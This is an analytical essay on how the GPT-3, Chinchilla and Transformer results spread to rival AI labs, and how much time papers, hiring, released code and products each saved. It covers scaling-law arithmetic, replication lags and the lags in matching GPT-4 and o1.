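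Skills were an obstacle too. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that one workshop participant compared models like GPT-3 to experiments at large particle accelerators, because they need teams with very different expertise. Even Meta, which had the money, took 23 months to publish its replica. Cottier later said that, on reflection, he probably wouldn't have classed Meta's model as a successful replication. If so, the first successful replication took longer than 23 months, but his six-month estimate stays the same because it doesn't depend on Meta.

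The paper may have saved the most time for companies that could barely afford a giant model and couldn't risk the money on an unproven idea. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had raised a reported $34.5 million in venture capital before it announced Jurassic-1, and a model of that size cost millions. Its managers probably wouldn't have spent that much in 2020 if OpenAI hadn't shown that the approach worked.

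Without GPT-3, AI21 would have had to wait for another lab to provide the proof. If DeepMind had then finished Gopher in mid-2021, six months later than it did, and still kept it quiet for a year, AI21 would have seen a public example in mid-2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. That is close to a worst case, since Google or Microsoft might well have published something first, and news also spreads through gossip and job changes. But a year's delay seems quite possible for a company in AI21's position, even if Google and DeepMind would have lost only a few months.

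## Did DeepMind's Chinchilla paper change how rivals trained their models?

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that GPT-3 and the models patterned on it were several times too large for their compute budgets. Within about a year, Meta, Bloomberg and the chip company Cerebras had all published models planned with DeepMind's results in mind. The paper clearly changed how labs trained their models, but it is harder to say how much time it saved them, because the correction took few resources to discover and some labs may already have made it.

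### Three ways to find the best split

If a lab's compute budget is fixed, the size of its model determines how much text it can train on. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to look for the model size that gives the lowest loss.

For the training-curve method, DeepMind trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it recorded which run had reached the lowest loss and how large that model was.

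For the fixed-budget method, DeepMind's researchers set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many different sizes at each one. A model that is too small can't make full use of the training text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough of it. A graph of loss against model size is therefore U-shaped, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

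For the formula method, they took an equation of the form that Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed in 2019 and fitted it to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The best split of compute C between parameters and tokens balances the other two terms, so N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)).

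| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan allocation | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Because an exponent of 0.5 is a square root, a lab with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Under the Kaplan allocation, it would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text.

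GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP shows how much this matters. Compute is about 6ND, and at 20 tokens per parameter D is 20N, so

6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10²³

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion

With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third of GPT-3's size on about 1 trillion tokens. By the training-curve method, a model with all 175 billion parameters should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 12 times the compute.

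### How good was the test?

DeepMind tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. The three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for that amount, and DeepMind chose 70 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. Professional forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

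The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because DeepMind had also improved its training method since then. It used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and changed how it split text into tokens. In a separate test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the more precise copy clearly beat Gopher's set-up. Some of Chinchilla's lead must have come from these changes.

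A smaller experiment avoided most of that problem. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each: one of the size they recommended, 2.8 billion parameters, and one of about the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended, 4.7 billion. The two had the same proportions and training settings, and the smaller one finished with a lower loss. But each used less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, so a rival in 2022 still had to trust DeepMind's extrapolation or repeat the work on a larger scale.

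### Why OpenAI's advice was wrong

Hoffmann's team blamed the error in Kaplan's results on the learning rate, which labs usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, suited to about 130 billion tokens, so their short runs ended before the rate had come down. Hoffmann's team thought this made short runs look less effective than they could be. Two groups tested the explanation in 2024 and found that the schedule accounted for little of the error.

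Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference between the two scaling laws to how OpenAI had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters in a large model, but they can make up half of a model with 20 million. By Pearce and Song's fit, if the best total size grows tenfold, from 20 million to 200 million, the part outside the embeddings grows about 17-fold, from 10 million to 174 million. A researcher who counts only that part will think the best size grows faster than it does.

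Pearce and Song then took DeepMind's results, excluded embeddings from the parameter count and looked only at the range of model sizes that OpenAI had studied. The exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models of their own and got an exponent of 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with them.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's error experimentally, then corrected it one step at a time. The paper analysed over 900 training runs, on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

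| Change to OpenAI's method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None (their reproduction) | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's own exponent was 0.88 before Kaplan and colleagues adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for the batch size, the amount of text in each training step.)

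The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a very low value. OpenAI used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest models should ideally have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so small models seemed to need a lot of data and larger ones only a little more. In their last step, Porian and colleagues went back to a constant learning rate and still got DeepMind's exponent, so the learning-rate schedule can't have been the main cause.

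One set of training runs in these experiments, together with the search for good settings, used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Any lab that could train a model like GPT-3 could therefore have checked OpenAI's advice first. Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which answer they were looking for, but the small amount of compute they needed suggests that another lab would have found the mistake fairly soon, especially as each new model cost more and its developer had more reason to check.

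### The mistake in DeepMind's own formula

DeepMind's paper contained an error too. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed data from about 240 of DeepMind's training runs, using the positions and colours of the dots in one of its charts, and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's published formula implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best at Chinchilla's scale, but its other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio it used to train Chinchilla.

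The fitting program stopped too early because DeepMind's researchers had set it to minimise the average error over the runs instead of the sum, and the average was small enough to meet the program's condition for stopping. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains why DeepMind reported an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter.

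*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a more precise reading of the same chart, which confirms an exponent of about 0.50 with a margin of error over forty times as wide as the one DeepMind reported. Researchers are still examining the other methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), for example, cites Czech and colleagues' study of systematic biases in the fixed-budget method.

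A rival that followed the faulty formula wouldn't have lost much. It would have trained a model about half the recommended size on almost twice as much text. By the corrected formula, this would have taken about 16% more compute to reach the same loss, but the finished model would have needed half as much compute to run.

### What rivals did next

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
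|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 180 billion | 1.0 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |
| LLaMA (largest) | Meta | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| LLaMA (smallest) | Meta | February 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
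| BloombergGPT | Bloomberg | March 2023 | 50 billion | 569 billion | 11 |
| Cerebras-GPT (largest) | Cerebras | March 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |

Meta is the clearest case. It had trained its replica of GPT-3 on about one token per parameter and published it about five weeks after the Chinchilla paper. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, whose largest version had almost the same number of parameters and training tokens as Chinchilla. Meta's paper on LLaMA discusses DeepMind's results directly, so they clearly influenced it. Meta also criticised DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and training data because it ignored the cost of running a finished model, and trained its smaller versions on far more text than DeepMind would have advised.

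Bloomberg used DeepMind's scaling laws to choose the size of its model for financial text, but it didn't have enough text to reach the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Cerebras used that ratio for a family of models, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that it was also close to the best choice on the Pile, a public collection of text. In its 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google confirmed that size and data should grow at about the same rate, and Besiroglu and colleagues count this as a replication. But Google could have learned of the result from DeepMind, its sister company, without the paper.

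Other labs adopted DeepMind's method but not its exact ratio of training text to parameters. According to Porian and colleagues, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the developers of a small model called MiniCPM repeated parts of the analysis on their own models. MiniCPM's developers concluded that they should train on more text per parameter than DeepMind had. DeepSeek found that the best split of computing power between model size and training text depends on the quality of the text, and that better text favours a larger model.

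Labs took time to adopt the Chinchilla paper's advice to train on more data per parameter. Tsinghua began training GLM-130B in May 2022, after the paper came out, with only about three tokens per parameter, though its researchers had presumably settled on the design some time before. The paper mainly changed what labs did with their largest budgets, since some smaller models had already been trained on many tokens per parameter. OpenAI had trained every version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the 13-billion-parameter version had 23 per parameter. In 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI trained a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, on about 400 billion tokens, or 67 per parameter.

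### Did OpenAI and Anthropic already know?

The Chinchilla paper saved OpenAI little or no time if OpenAI had already corrected its own advice before March 2022. There is little evidence that OpenAI had done so, apart from one outsider's forum post.

It is unclear whether the Chinchilla paper changed how OpenAI trained GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, five months after the paper came out, and has never published the model's size or how much text it was trained on. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) think it unlikely that OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 without a better understanding of scaling laws. This is an inference, and OpenAI could have gained that understanding from DeepMind's paper or from its own experiments. OpenAI may have had time to read the paper and change its plan, but only if the training run was fairly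 short.

There is slightly more evidence about Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan and several of his co-authors on the 2020 scaling-law paper had moved. In December 2021 Anthropic described a model with 52 billion parameters that it had trained on 400 billion tokens, or nearly 8 per parameter. If Anthropic had started from GPT-3 and scaled down with the 2020 exponents, it would have used the same compute to train a model of about 89 billion parameters on 230 billion tokens. DeepMind's rule would have given about 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens for that compute.

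Three months before the Chinchilla paper, Anthropic was already training a smaller model on more text than the old advice suggested. Its researchers may have noticed that the advice was off, or they may just have wanted a model that was cheaper to run in experiments. Saying that Anthropic knew the right answer would be speculation, and its model was still too large by DeepMind's rule.

### How much compute and time the correction saved

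Ho and colleagues estimated the saving by comparing the lowest loss a lab could reach under each scaling law. They found that switching to the Chinchilla allocation was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times as much at the scale of PaLM. The gain grows with compute because the two laws' recommendations move further apart. Epoch AI describes the switch as worth 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, which follows from a twofold to fourfold gain if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months.

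The estimate in months is very uncertain. The published version of Ho and colleagues' study gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, so a fourfold gain could equal anything from 4 to 44 months of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year, at which a twofold to fourfold gain would equal 6 to 12 months. These figures measure how long the field as a whole usually takes to become that much more efficient, not how long a particular rival would have to wait, since it could also catch up by buying more compute.

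Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7 for the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. With compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, a lab that kept the old allocation would have needed

ln(3.7) / ln(4.1) ≈ 0.93 years

or about 11 months, to make up for it. This agrees well with the 8 to 16 months, but the two estimates aren't independent. Both treat DeepMind's scaling law as the truth and assume that labs would otherwise have followed the Kaplan allocation, although nobody knows which recipe many of them used.

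Models with a published size and amount of training text don't require an assumed recipe. DeepMind's formula estimates the loss each model should have reached, and the smallest compute budget that could have reached the same loss with the best split between model size and training text. The gain is the model's actual compute divided by that budget. The table shows the gain for four models, using DeepMind's original formula and the version that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. The last column shows how long a lab would need to make up the corrected gain if its compute grew 4.1-fold a year.

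| Model | Gain, original formula | Gain, corrected formula | Time to make up the corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 months |
| Gopher | 3.1 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Megatron-Turing | 4.9 | 2.9 | 9 months |
| PaLM | 2.9 | 1.7 | 5 months |

The corrected gains are much smaller because the faulty formula exaggerated the value of extra text. Ho and colleagues released their estimate a month before the replication, so they probably used the faulty formula. Their fourfold gain for PaLM is therefore probably too high. PaLM lost less than Megatron-Turing, a model of almost the same size, because Google trained it on nearly three times as much text.

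These figures are rough because the formula comes from models of up to 16 billion parameters and doesn't account for differences in labs' training text and vocabulary. It predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for the 51-billion-parameter alternative, so even a small error in the formula would change the gain substantially.

For a lab like Meta, which was still training on one token per parameter in early 2022, the paper probably saved about four to nine months of growth in compute, or less if Meta would soon have found the mistake itself. Rerunning OpenAI's experiments would have cost Meta very little, but it had shown no sign of planning to. The paper seems most likely to have sped up labs in this position by three to six months. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the speed-up may have been close to zero.

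### Beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Few developers now stop training at 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this figure is best only for a lab that wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that sells access to a model also has to pay for the computation needed to run it, which is about two operations per parameter for each token processed.

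The compute used to train GPT-3 could instead have trained a 51-billion-parameter model. By the corrected formula, a 25-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss as that model if it trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, or about 110 per parameter. Training the smaller model would take about a third more compute, but once deployed it would need half as much to process each token, so it would use less compute overall after processing about 1.9 trillion tokens. Google said in spring 2025 that it was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month across its products.

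Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, or over 1,100 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version. The leading American labs don't publish these numbers for their best models. According to Porian and colleagues, researchers who study such long training runs, including Sardana and Frankle, still use DeepMind's law as their reference point. Sardana and Frankle added the cost of running a model to the calculation in 2023.

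## Was it the papers, or people, code and products, that carried the ideas?

Meta learned DeepMind's training rule by reading about it. But labs also learn from each other by hiring, reusing released software and trying competitors' products, and much of that would have happened without the four papers. Crediting a paper with everything a rival learned about a result therefore overstates the paper's effect.

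### When the authors changed employers

All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper have left Google (Advisor Perspectives, 2023), and many of those who wrote the other three papers have moved too. The table shows some of their moves to competing labs.

| Person | Paper | Move | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez | Transformer | Left Google in September 2019 to found Cohere | 27 months |
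| Łukasz Kaiser | Transformer | Joined OpenAI in mid-2021 | 4 years |
| Noam Shazeer | Transformer | Announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026 | 9 years |
| Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and others | Scaling laws and GPT-3 | Left OpenAI from late 2020 to found Anthropic | About 11 and 7 months |
| Arthur Mensch | Chinchilla | Co-founded Mistral in spring 2023 | 13 months |

OpenAI can't have got the Transformer by hiring its inventors, because none of the eight joined before Kaiser, who arrived a year after GPT-3. The company of another inventor, Gomez, sells Transformer-based language technology to businesses, but it started after OpenAI had built GPT-2.

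Hiring might have mattered more if Google had kept the design secret. One of the eight, Illia Polosukhin, left Google in February 2017, four months before the paper came out. He could have explained self-attention to a new employer, but he started his own company. Gomez was apparently the next to leave for a language-model company, and by then somebody outside Google would probably have found the design anyway.

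Anthropic learned nothing from the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers, because its founders had written them. Mistral would have known the Chinchilla rule even without Mensch, because two of his co-founders came from the team behind Meta's LLaMA, which had already used the paper. But if DeepMind had kept the rule secret, Mensch would still have known it when he left. The rule, "use about 20 tokens per parameter", is also short enough to pass on in conversation, so it was probably the hardest of the four results to keep secret for long.

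Leaks and theft seem to have played little part. Cottier found no leaks or thefts involving a GPT-3-like model, and a security specialist at Anthropic couldn't recall any theft of a machine-learning model, though a successful theft might go unnoticed. Cottier also suspects that researchers at different labs sometimes tell each other about unpublished models, and at least two developers at leading labs agreed.

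### What a paper leaves out

A new employee can bring knowledge that labs rarely publish, such as which training runs failed and how the team rescued the others. One researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that a lab needs enough compute to train its model several times, "since the first try will probably not work". DeepMind's Gopher paper credits eight people with making efficient use of the hardware and seven with pipelining, which passes the work through a chain of chips. (Some names appear in both groups.) A rival could read the paper and still have nobody who knew how to do this work.

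It is hard to say how much time someone with experience from inside OpenAI saves a rival lab. Anthropic and the volunteer group EleutherAI both started building large models around the end of 2020. Anthropic had people who had built GPT-3, and a year later it described a model that had used about 40% of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI had to rely on papers and public software, and it took about 13 months to finish a model that used 30% of GPT-3's compute. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic also had to set up a company in that time, while EleutherAI's volunteers worked part-time and waited for chips. Still, experience from inside OpenAI doesn't seem to have saved years.

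Labs act as if departing staff carry something valuable. Google DeepMind has stopped some employees from joining competitors for months after they quit, and has kept some senior researchers on paid leave for a full year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). The company presumably expects much of what these researchers know to be out of date after a year. But the leave also discourages people from quitting, so its length is only a rough guide to how long their knowledge stays valuable.

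These rules haven't stopped staff from moving between labs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). Staff moves may well matter more for spreading ideas now than they did in 2017, since the leading labs publish less.

Shazeer's career shows that labs will pay for a researcher's future work. He left Google in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI, and in 2024 Google brought him back with some of his researchers for a reported $2.7 billion (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). Google already owned the Transformer, so it can't have been paying for the 2017 idea. He went on to help lead its Gemini models, and *Transformer先驱离开谷歌加入OpenAI，奥尔特曼：等了10年* (Yicai, 2026) reports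 industry talk that he solved key problems in training them. He is now to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture.

OpenAI took a long time to hire Shazeer. Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with him since OpenAI's beginnings, before the Transformer paper existed. A researcher can also join only one lab at a time, whereas every lab could read the Transformer paper the day it came out.

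### Settings, code, data and weights

The GPT-3 paper listed the model's hyperparameters, the settings that a lab chooses before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. A lab without this list has to find good values by trial and error, usually on smaller models. Cottier first estimated what the search costs. His own guess was 35% of a project's total compute, while a researcher at an industry lab suggested about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own:

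0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 10% ≈ 16%

He then halved the result, because a lab without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. That leaves a saving of 8% of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3, or about $440,000, with a 90% interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million. For a lab whose compute budget grows 5-fold a year, an 8% saving equals less than three weeks of growth, and the top of his range, 20%, equals about seven weeks.

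Cottier made similar estimates for code, training data and weights, which are the finished model's parameters.

| What was open or closed | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, published | Any lab replicating GPT-3 | 8% of compute saved | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings, published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had released it | EleutherAI | 2 months saved | 1 to 6 months |
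| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had released it | Meta | 2 weeks saved | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Lack of large datasets and the code to prepare them | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, released in 2022 | Progress on specific tasks | Half a month gained | 0 to 2 months |

Cottier based these guesses on project records and says he is highly uncertain about them. For EleutherAI's code, he looked at how long the group had worked on its own software, which was more than a year. Meta's whole project took about 11 weeks, so there was much less time to save.

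Released code helps inexperienced groups most. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate who later helped lead EleutherAI, tried to reproduce GPT-2 using OpenAI's released code. He told Toby Shevlane, whose Oxford doctoral thesis studied the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3, that the code was "basically 80% of what you need". Leahy had never used a Transformer before, and the project took him about 200 hours. His model was much worse than GPT-2, though, and a researcher who had built a similar model thought Leahy had trained his on too little text.

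The weights came too late to help the leading labs much. Meta and the BigScience project released theirs about two years after the GPT-3 paper, when Google and DeepMind already had better models. Outsiders could use the weights to test prompts or fine-tune a model for a particular job, but a lab that wanted a stronger model still had to train one from scratch. Cottier was also 90% confident that code released this late saved the top developers no more than a month.

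### How NVIDIA's software helped others match GPT-3

OpenAI neither released nor explained the software it had used to train GPT-3. That was a serious omission, because GPT-3 was too big for one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up about 350 gigabytes, several times the memory of any GPU at the time. A lab therefore has to split the model across many GPUs and keep them all busy while they exchange results.

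The chip maker NVIDIA had already tackled this problem. In 2019 it released Megatron-LM, the code it had used to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model based largely on GPT-2. The software splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer among several GPUs, which each do part of the multiplication and then combine their results. In 2021 NVIDIA's engineers described how to use this method alongside other ways of dividing the work, so that a lab could train one model on thousands of GPUs. AI21 Labs, Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI all built on Megatron-LM for their large models. Sid Black of EleutherAI found it frustrating to extend but "really fast".

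Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. One lab keeps its model closed, but others release tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each release makes it easier for somebody else to build a similar model. OpenAI published GPT-2, NVIDIA built software for larger models of that kind, and companies with no access to OpenAI's code then used NVIDIA's software to match GPT-3. Cottier rates software tools as the most important part of the cascade so far, followed by the details that accumulate in research papers.

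NVIDIA released Megatron-LM, its code for training giant models, about eight months before the GPT-3 paper, so other labs would have had it without the paper. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to help, since anyone who used the code was likely to train on its chips. Some of the time that AI21 or Meta seems to have gained from OpenAI's publication therefore came from NVIDIA's code. This doesn't apply to Google or DeepMind, which trained their models with Google's own software.

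### GPT-3's quiet first weeks

OpenAI didn't want the GPT-3 paper to attract much attention. A staff member told Shevlane that publishing "a really big, dull paper" had seemed the responsible course. The researchers filled it with graphs and discussion of the model's weaknesses, put little emphasis on examples of the model's writing, and announced the paper on Twitter without the usual company blog post.

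This worked for about six weeks. Google measures search interest on a scale where the busiest week of the year is 100. Interest in "GPT-3" stayed at 1 or 2 from the paper's release on 28 May until 11 July, then rose to 36, and reached 100 in the week of 19 July. Shevlane also downloaded about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The number of tweets rose from almost none to a peak of about 900 every three hours, not counting retweets.

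People could now try the model. In June OpenAI had begun offering access through an API, a service that lets customers send text to a model on the company's computers. Early users posted the results, and the most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software. The paper had contained no demonstration as vivid as these.

Searches and tweets mostly measure public interest, and a language researcher at DeepMind would have heard about GPT-3 without Twitter. But researchers don't usually control budgets of several million dollars, and a manager who would never have read a long technical paper could understand a demonstration of GPT-3 writing code. Naver says it turned to very large models in the second half of 2020, which fits the July demonstrations at least as well as the May paper.

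Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the spread of similar models. His six-month estimate for DeepMind and Google includes the effects of this publicity, the paper and any inside knowledge.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had known about the Transformer for more than five years. Google had also trained a model larger than GPT-3 and built its own chatbots. OpenAI published no research paper with ChatGPT, so Google's engineers can't have learned much about technique from the release.

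Google nevertheless reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company greatly expanded its efforts to catch up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Pichai also called in Google's founders for several meetings about speeding up AI development, according to New York Times reporting cited in ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Google's leaders had seen that millions of people wanted a product like ChatGPT and that it might draw them away from Google Search.

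This is strong evidence that a product can push a rival to act when years of papers had not. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT sped up Google's research, because Google had been scaling up its language models well before its release. Google had also put BERT, which is a Transformer, into its search engine in 2019, although Advisor Perspectives describes the Transformer as in "relative hibernation" at Google for years. ChatGPT mainly changed how urgently Google turned its research into products for the public.

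Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" as Google's Gemini gained ground (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). By then the leading labs had largely stopped publishing how they trained their best models, but they could still see what their competitors' models could do.

### How much credit is left for the papers

The Transformer estimate hardly changes. None of its inventors reached OpenAI in time to matter, and Google had no product that would have revealed the design. Google released its code with the paper, but anyone who can read the code can work out the design, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between the paper and the code. Chinchilla is similar. DeepMind released neither the model's weights nor a product based on it, so in 2022 other labs had to learn the rule from the paper or by word of mouth.

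For GPT-3, accounting for the other routes greatly reduces the paper's estimated effect. If OpenAI had withheld the paper but still opened its API, rivals would have seen the demonstrations in July 2020. A manager persuaded by the paper in late May would then have started about seven weeks later. Finding good training settings might have taken up to three more weeks, by Cottier's central estimate. The total delay would have been about ten weeks, compared with his estimate of six months for GPT-3 as a whole.

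Ten weeks may be too low, because the demonstrations didn't explain why GPT-3 was so good. A rival might have suspected a clever new method and spent months looking for it. The paper showed that OpenAI had only made a familiar design much bigger. But OpenAI's scaling-law paper had already pointed to scale in January, and people at rival labs could have asked friends at OpenAI. Two to four months seems a fairer estimate of the time the GPT-3 paper alone saved DeepMind and Google.

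## How fast do rivals catch up when the method is kept back?

The estimate that the GPT-3 paper alone saved DeepMind and Google two to four months rests on a hypothetical case in which OpenAI sold access to the model without explaining how it had built it. OpenAI later did almost exactly that with two other models. Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about four months to come close to o1, previewed in September 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind had also held back some earlier results for months before publishing them.

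### The months before GPT-3 and Gopher became public

Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four months, though he has little confidence in this figure. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, recalls that in 2020 the company had just trained GPT-3. If his memory is right, the deliberate delay was at most about two months.

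A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper because of worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area. The same person considered the delay minor ("it's months, it doesn't really count") but found it nerve-racking, because OpenAI would have lost out if another lab had published first.

DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for longer, publishing the paper a year after training the model. If testing and writing again took three months, DeepMind delayed the paper by nine months. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier guesses that it delayed the paper for the same reason. Testing and writing may take more than three months, though. Meta published its replica of GPT-3 four months after training it, and by that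 standard each delay was a month shorter.

Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. That is plausible for GPT-3, although its four-month delay can't have set anyone back by more than four months. It is less plausible for Gopher. During the year DeepMind kept Gopher secret, six other companies or partnerships finished models of GPT-3's class, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained one with nearly twice as many parameters as Gopher. They already had the GPT-3 paper, and publishing Gopher earlier would have added only refinements.

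GPT-2 is a useful comparison because OpenAI published the method and withheld only the largest finished model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the full version in November. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a copy that performed slightly worse. They used free computing time from Google worth about $500,000, though one of them told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient team could have done it for under $10,000. Even with a public method and modest costs, a copy took six months to appear, probably partly because it took a while for anyone to decide to make one.

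### Matching GPT-4 and o1 without a paper

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI has since built an index that combines many tests of language models into one score. GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Openly available models took longer to catch up with the first version of GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched it after about 16 months, as Time reported from an Epoch AI study led by Cottier.

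OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so its lead over Anthropic was about a year and a half when counted from the end of training.

The second case is o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of useful intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said that o1 had learned this by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, but it didn't publish the detailed method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model two months after o1's preview, and Google released an experimental one in December 2024. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, followed in January 2025, four months after o1's preview.

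R1 also seems to have taken less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek was close behind OpenAI on at least some tests. DeepSeek published its method, so later labs could learn from its paper. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model only five weeks after R1, which was probably too soon for it to have depended on DeepSeek's work.

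McGrew says OpenAI worked on reasoning "for years", starting in earnest in 2021, and he was struck that the technique reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "just in a few months". He is well placed to say how long OpenAI took, but he can't know when the other labs began, and some may already have made substantial progress. He mentions that public work had already given glimpses of the idea, such as asking a model to think step by step. He also says OpenAI was starting to experiment in this direction in 2020, before Anthropic's founders left.

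| Result | What outsiders received | A rival's match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper and smaller versions | Brown University students, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper, then paid access | Gopher, trained by December 2020 but secret | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper, then paid access | HyperCLOVA, announced May 2021 | 12 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Product only | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | About 12 months |
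| o1, September 2024 | Product and a broad description | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

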